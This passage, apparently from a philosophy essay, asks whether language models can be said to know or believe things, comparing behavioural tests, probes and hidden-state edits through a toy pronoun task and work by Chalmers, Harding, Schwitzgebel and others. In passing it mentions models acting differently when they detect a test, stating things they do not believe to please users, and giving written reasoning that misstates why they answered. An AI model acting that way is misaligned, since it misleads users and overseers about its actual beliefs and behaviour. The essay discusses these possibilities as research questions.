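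The two accounts differ partly in degree, but moving from the shallowest description to the next also makes inner states part of what knowing is. If knowing depends on inner causes, editing a hidden state directly tests for something that knowing requires, whereas if knowing is only outward behaviour, the edit can at most help researchers predict that behaviour.

Neither method corresponds neatly to one depth of description. A gain contains less information than even the shallowest description, because it reduces the behaviour of two networks to a difference in scores. Probing examines the network's internal representations, but the result doesn't establish a function for what the probe finds until someone shows how the network uses it.

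### What would count as knowing that Keller was mentioned

For a behaviourist, a network knows that the text has mentioned Keller if it is disposed to make the right choices across all kinds of text, such as writing "She" when the text has mentioned her and "Anna Keller" when it hasn't. For a functionalist, the network must have a state that earlier mentions typically cause and that leads it to make these choices.

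To see where the accounts disagree, we need a third network that works like Block's lookup machine. It lists every text up to a certain length, each with the answer the mention network would give. Its hidden state is just the number of an entry in this randomly ordered list. The table compares the three networks. Its results for the two methods come from one-person biographies, where the extra label can't improve on any network's answers.

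| Network | Gain | Linear probe | Behaviourist | Functionalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Zero | Reads prior mention | Doesn't know | Doesn't know |
| Mention | Zero | Reads prior mention | Knows | Knows |
| Lookup | Zero | Does no better than its baseline | Knows | Doesn't know |

Both accounts distinguish the position network from the mention network, but neither method does. The behaviourist can point out that the two networks give different answers when the text introduces Tom Reyes. The functionalist can add that the position network's record of prior mention has no effect on what it writes.

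The two accounts differ only on the lookup network. The probe fails to find prior mention there, which matches the functionalist's view that the network only looks up answers, but the match is a coincidence. A more powerful probe could memorise the list and read prior mention from the entry number, and the functionalist would still hold the same view.

A network can also have the relevant state without showing it in its choices, like Putnam's super-spartans. The network based on Ravulapalli and Chadha's counterexample always writes the name, which scores 0, although the pronoun's score rises from −2 to −1 after a prior mention. A behaviourist looking only at these choices would conclude that the network doesn't know whom the text has mentioned. But language models often pick words at random according to their probabilities instead of always taking the word with the highest score. If this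 network did that, using the standard conversion from scores to probabilities, it would write a pronoun 27 percent of the time after a prior mention and 12 percent otherwise. The behaviourist could count this as a disposition that always taking the highest score conceals, as foam conceals the brittleness of a glass.

A full language model offers many more kinds of behaviour to test. Researchers can ask it whether the text has mentioned Keller, or see whether it later calls her "a baker" or "the baker". If it gets all of these right in a wide range of texts, a behaviourist has good reason to say that it knows whether she has been mentioned. A functionalist would also want to know what produces the answers. If an edit that makes the model write "Anna Keller" instead of "She" also changes its answer to the question from yes to no, the same state probably contributes to both. If the answer stays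 the same, the model may keep track of prior mentions separately for the two tasks, and the functionalist would have to decide whether this is one piece of knowledge or two.

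## Whether ascribing knowledge to a model requires looking inside it

Suppose a language model writes "She" in the right places and answers correctly when asked whether the text has mentioned Keller. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to say that the model knows she has been mentioned. Part of the dispute is about what belief and knowledge are, and so whether two models could behave alike in every possible situation and still believe different things. They also disagree about whether researchers can find out what a model believes from its behaviour alone. Most of the philosophers below write about belief, but their arguments are relevant to knowledge too, since knowing something normally involves believing it.

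### Similar behaviour, different workings

Grzankowski criticises "black-box" research, which judges models only by their inputs and outputs. The main example is a 2023 study in which Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft gave GPT-4 new problems in mathematics, coding, law and other fields, and concluded that it showed "sparks" of general intelligence. They drew on psychological research about intelligence to design their tests. When a child passes such a test, psychologists have other reasons to think that the child is reasoning rather than mimicking, since children's brains resemble those of adults and have the same evolutionary history. Language models lack this resemblance and are trained on huge amounts of text from the internet, so the same score is weaker evidence of intelligence.

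Grzankowski's central premise is that how a system does a task matters to whether it does it intelligently. Block's lookup machine is an imaginary example, but Grzankowski also has a real one. Wang and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes a sentence that begins "After John and Mary went to the shops" and ends "John gave a bottle of milk to ___". They found attention heads that together carry out three steps:

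1. Find all the names in the sentence.
2. Discard any name that occurs more than once.
3. Output the remaining name.

A person would choose "Mary" because John is doing the giving and people don't usually give things to themselves. Grzankowski concludes that GPT-2 Small gets the right answer without the grasp of language it seems to have.

But a behavioural test could reveal this too. In "John and Mary went to the shops. Mary was thirsty, so John gave a bottle of milk to ___", both names occur twice. A network that followed only these three steps would have no name left to choose, while a competent reader would still choose Mary. Grzankowski acknowledges that investigators exposed Clever Hans by observing more of his behaviour.

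A second example makes a better case for looking inside. Two models have turned down every Hispanic American who applied for a mortgage. One represents applicants' ethnicity and uses it. The other responds to a meaningless combination of facts that happens to pick out the same people. Grzankowski thinks a bank should shut down both models, but only one is implementing racism. Researchers could tell the models apart by testing an invented applicant who has the odd combination but isn't Hispanic, but they would have to know which combination to try and might never find it without examining the models' workings.

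Grzankowski's argument supports a claim about evidence most strongly when researchers don't know which inputs would distinguish two explanations. To support a claim about what belief is, it has to be based on systems that give the same answer to every input, like the mention network and the lookup network that copies its answers.

Grzankowski thinks evidence like that from Othello-GPT could show real intelligence. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained this transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could read the contents of each square from the network's hidden states. When the researchers edited those states as if they had changed a piece on the board, the network predicted moves that fit the altered board. Grzankowski follows the philosopher Fred Dretske, who held that a state represents something if it reliably indicates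 that thing and the system has come to use it for that reason. Training can bring this about without an engineer deciding what each state stands for. If the edits had merely disrupted the network's play, they would not have supported this interpretation.

### A log of a model's beliefs and goals

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, asks for methods that would reveal everything important that a model believes, wants and considers probable. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes. A proposition is a claim that can be true or false, such as "the text has mentioned Keller", and a model might believe it, doubt it or suppose it. Listing the concepts active in a model would not be enough, because "kill" and "humans" could be part of either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The attitude also matters, since a model that believes a war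 has started is very different from one that has war as its goal.

Chalmers calls the ideal method "thought logging". A separate system would receive the details of a model's computations and any relevant facts about its environment, and write a running list of the model's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, 80 percent confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. The log could instead include only attitudes that are active or important.

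Probes fall short of this in several ways:

- Researchers usually have to train a separate probe for each proposition, so they won't discover a belief that they didn't think to look for.
- To train the probe, they need to know when the proposition is true. That is easy in Othello but much harder in most realistic situations.
- A probe detects information, and only an intervention can show that the model uses it.
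- Probes suit states that resemble beliefs. It isn't clear how to train one for goals without already knowing what the model's goals are.

Feng and colleagues (2024) partly removed the need for a separate probe for every proposition. One of their probes finds people's names in the hidden states, another finds countries, and a third matches names with countries. Together they can produce statements such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only of types the researchers chose in advance. Sparse autoencoders can find features that nobody was looking for, though Chalmers thinks they are better suited to concepts than to whole propositions. The reasoning that some models write out before answering is already in sentences, but it is often an inaccurate account of why the model gave its answer.

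Thought logging assumes that a model's computations and environment determine its attitudes, by rules that researchers could learn. Chalmers notes that most theories of these rules appeal to what a state carries information about, how the system uses it, or both, but no theory is complete. He also argues that researchers can use a broad notion of attitude that doesn't require a mind, in reply to the objection that models have no minds and therefore no beliefs to log. In this broad sense, even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has a goal. Thought logging can then proceed, but a log of such attitudes wouldn't show that a model has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

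The best evidence for a log would be that it predicted what the model did in new situations. Chalmers describes an experiment that shows how a log could fail this test. Meng and colleagues (2022) edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But when later researchers gave such a model the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The log entry "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would have predicted the travel advice but not this failure.

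### Testing behaviour in many contexts

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that attempts to match internal features with beliefs and desires are too fragile to answer the questions that matter most, such as when to trust a model. Researchers typically list the characteristics of a belief, find a candidate state inside the model and check it against the list. One such list, from Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), requires the states to be accurate, fit together, work the same way across subjects and guide the model's output.

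Friedman and Duede's main objection is that states other than beliefs could meet these requirements. A lawyer may proceed in court as if a client were innocent without believing it, which philosophers call acceptance. Like a belief, acceptance guides what the lawyer says and has to fit with the rest of the case. But a belief should respond to evidence and stay the same from one context to another, whereas acceptance depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to tell these states apart. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones might be detecting something else, such as whether experts widely believe them.

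Some probing results are fragile. One probe for truth, trained only on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. Later researchers largely overcame this problem, and Bürger and colleagues found two directions related to truth, one general and one sensitive to negation.

Othello-GPT is another of their examples. Linear probes had trouble reading whether a piece was black or white, but Nanda and colleagues found that they could read whether it belonged to the player about to move. To get the piece's colour from this, a probe would also have to take account of whose turn it was, and a linear probe can't compute that combination, just as it can't compute the XOR task. Friedman and Duede take this as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a model. Grzankowski counts it as progress, because further experiments narrowed down what the network represents. Grzankowski's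 interpretation seems fairer, since the better description came from more work on the hidden states.

Friedman and Duede propose that researchers treat language models as conversational agents and vary the conversation. Researchers could change the model's training or instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools available to it, and how much of the earlier conversation it can see. The tests should be "severe", meaning that a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis about it were false. As an example, they cite Geng and colleagues (2025), who asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and also had them choose between single-use and reusable utensils. After the models debated an issue or read about it, their stated views shifted significantly, and their choices also shifted.

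The argument depends on the premise that researchers can separate belief from states like acceptance only by observing behaviour in varied contexts. They probably need varied contexts, but they can also record hidden states in each one. Suppose a prompt states that the reader has lost the first page of the bakery text, so the model should write "Anna Keller" instead of "She". If a probe can still read prior mention from the hidden states, and the model's output still states that the text has mentioned Keller, the instruction has changed only how the model uses the information. If the probe's reading changes along with the word, the probe may be detecting the choice of word rather than prior mention.

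Behaviour can be as ambiguous as a probe's result. The models in the plastics experiment may have changed their beliefs, or they may only have adapted their answers to the conversation. Friedman and Duede reply that the finding is useful either way, and for some purposes they are right. A developer who wants to know when a model's choices will drift doesn't need to know whether it has beliefs. But Friedman and Duede admit that results from one context may not hold in another, and that models may act differently when they detect a test. Their case would be weaker if an internal measure kept predicting behaviour as the context changed, and stronger if such measures kept failing outside the data researchers used to build them.

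### Belief as a matter of surface facts

Friedman and Duede largely set aside the question of what belief is, which Schwitzgebel takes up in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*. Superficialism is the view that fairly obvious facts about someone determine what they believe. To believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so when asked, to refuse to wear them, to feel revolted by them and to think less of the taste of a friend who buys a pair. As long as this pattern is robust, it doesn't matter what sort of brain or low-level architecture produces it.

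The "surface" in this theory is broader than a behaviourist's because it includes conscious experiences, such as the revulsion, and dispositions to enter other mental states, such as the disposition to draw a conclusion from the belief. Schwitzgebel thinks Ramsey's technique could in principle define these other states in terms of behaviour and experience.

One of Schwitzgebel's arguments is about why people talk about beliefs. If we used "belief" only for people with ordinary brains, and "schmelief" for people who had all the same dispositions but were built differently, we would soon want a word for what both groups had in common. That word would be more useful than the other two because we could apply it to a new acquaintance without knowing what was inside their head. Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits such as extraversion, which we ascribe to people because of how they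 tend to act and feel, whatever the neural explanation.

The premise here is that we care about beliefs only because we care about what people would do, feel and infer. Grzankowski's mortgage models seem to be a counterexample, since they make the same decisions but a bank should care how they reach them. A superficialist can answer that the models' potential behaviour differs, because they would treat some invented applicants differently. But this answer doesn't work for the lookup network, which matches the mention network on every text in its list. A superficialist who considers only behaviour on those texts has to say that both networks know the same things. Schwitzgebel's own theory is stricter, because it counts anything without conscious experience as a borderline believer at best.

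That creates a difficulty for language models, since Schwitzgebel doesn't expect researchers to agree on whether AI systems are conscious. The proposed solution is a new term, "belief*", for a state that requires the right behavioural dispositions but no conscious experience. A model has the belief* that the text has mentioned Keller if it writes, answers questions and draws conclusions accordingly in a wide range of situations. If it stops doing so whenever the wording changes, that is evidence against the belief*. Hidden states aren't part of what makes something a belief*, but they can help researchers predict untested behaviour.

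### Harding's three criteria

Jacqueline Harding's framework in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* combines internal and behavioural evidence. It sets three criteria for saying that a network's hidden states represent a property of the input, and uses probes to test each.

| Criterion | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The hidden states carry information about the property | A probe predicts the property on new inputs with an error below a chosen threshold |
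| Use | The network uses this information for its task | An edit that makes probes less certain about the property makes the output worse |
| Misrepresentation | A hidden state could, at least in principle, get the property wrong | An edit that moves probes' predictions towards the true value makes the output better |

Both edits must leave probes for other properties with about the same predictions as before. They must also affect every accurate probe that could plausibly resemble how later layers read the hidden state. Otherwise, an edit might change what one probe reads but leave the network's own source of information intact. Write h for the original hidden state, h′ for the edited one, and H(g(h)) for the uncertainty in probe g's prediction. The edit in the Use test must then satisfy this condition for every such probe:

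H(g(h′)) > H(g(h))

The position network passes the Information test but fails the others. A probe can read b (1 after a prior mention, 0 otherwise) perfectly from the network's hidden state. Changing b to 0.5 makes the probe assign equal probability to prior mention and no prior mention, but the network's output stays the same because the pronoun's score depends only on the position of the gap. For the same reason, correcting a wrong value of b wouldn't improve the output.

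The mention network passes all three. Its score is 2b − 1, so changing b to 0.5 brings the score to 0, and the network no longer prefers the right answer. When it mistakes Anna Keller for Anna Kellner and sets b to 1, changing b to 0 improves the output by replacing "She" with "Anna Keller".

Harding illustrates the Misrepresentation test with an imagined case in which BERT wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. If that is the reason for the mistake, an edit that makes probes classify the word as a noun should raise the probability that BERT assigns to "grammatical". A network that never made mistakes would have nothing for this test to correct, though it might still be capable of making them. Failing this test is therefore weaker evidence against representation than failing the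 Use test.

Other philosophers doubt that a definition of representation needs the Misrepresentation criterion. Herrmann and Levinstein call it redundant for their purposes, and Chalmers sees it more as a requirement on a good theory than as something that determines what a state represents. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain anything. The paper also objects to criteria tied to a particular task, because they make claims about representation less general. The test is still worth running, because an edit is unlikely to correct a mistake by accident.

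The framework's main assumption is that probes can stand in for the network's later layers. Researchers can't try every possible probe or check every other property, so Harding recommends training several probes and treating representation as a matter of degree. If researchers can't change the information about one property without changing the information about another, it may be indeterminate which property the hidden state represents. Harding's criteria also apply only to parts of a network, so a hidden state could meet all three without the model as a whole believing anything.

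### Representations and stable behaviour

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) hold that a model must have both internal representations and robust dispositions to act if it is to have beliefs and desires. They consider the evidence for representations strong. Probes read the board from Othello-GPT's internal states with an error rate of only 1.7 percent. Li and colleagues' edits to those states changed the network's predictions in the expected way. This makes it unlikely that the network stores only the list of moves and that a powerful probe has learned to work out the board from it, in which case the network would pass Harding's Information test but fail the Use test. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers left out of training all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and the network did just as well on those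 games.

The strongest reason to require internal representations, and not just correct behavior, is the lookup network, which stores an answer for every possible text. Anyone who denies that this network knows whom the text has mentioned has to care about what is inside a model. But a real language model can't store that many answers, so correct behavior across a wide enough range of new situations is good evidence that it has internal representations. Researchers can therefore often ascribe knowledge without looking inside, even if knowledge depends partly on what is there.

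Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence for robust dispositions inconclusive. They discuss experiments in which GPT-3 and GPT-4 adapted their strategies in economic games, but both models are long out of date. In their view, the most serious problem is that slightly rewording a question can change a model's answer, which makes it hard to see the model as acting on settled beliefs.

They suggest two possible replies. One is that each conversation may create a separate agent with its own beliefs and goals. Researchers could test this idea by rewording a question within a single conversation, and frequent reversals would count against it. The shifts in the plastics experiment don't refute it, since an agent may reasonably change its mind after a debate.

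Alternatively, a model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. This is harder to test through behaviour alone, because almost any answer could be an attempt to please the user. Goldstein and Levinstein think that researchers' "perfect internal access" to models will help settle such questions. Friedman and Duede reply that perfect access may be neither necessary nor sufficient for identifying a model's goals, because researchers may also need to see what it chooses in different environments.

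Researchers could address both points by asking a model in several ways whether the text has mentioned Keller, until it gives conflicting answers, and examining its hidden states each time. Suppose they find the same information about prior mention whichever answer the model gives, and editing that information changes how the model writes about Keller in other tasks. The model would then probably have a stable belief that some of its answers don't express. If the information changes with the answer, there is little reason to credit the model with a stable belief.
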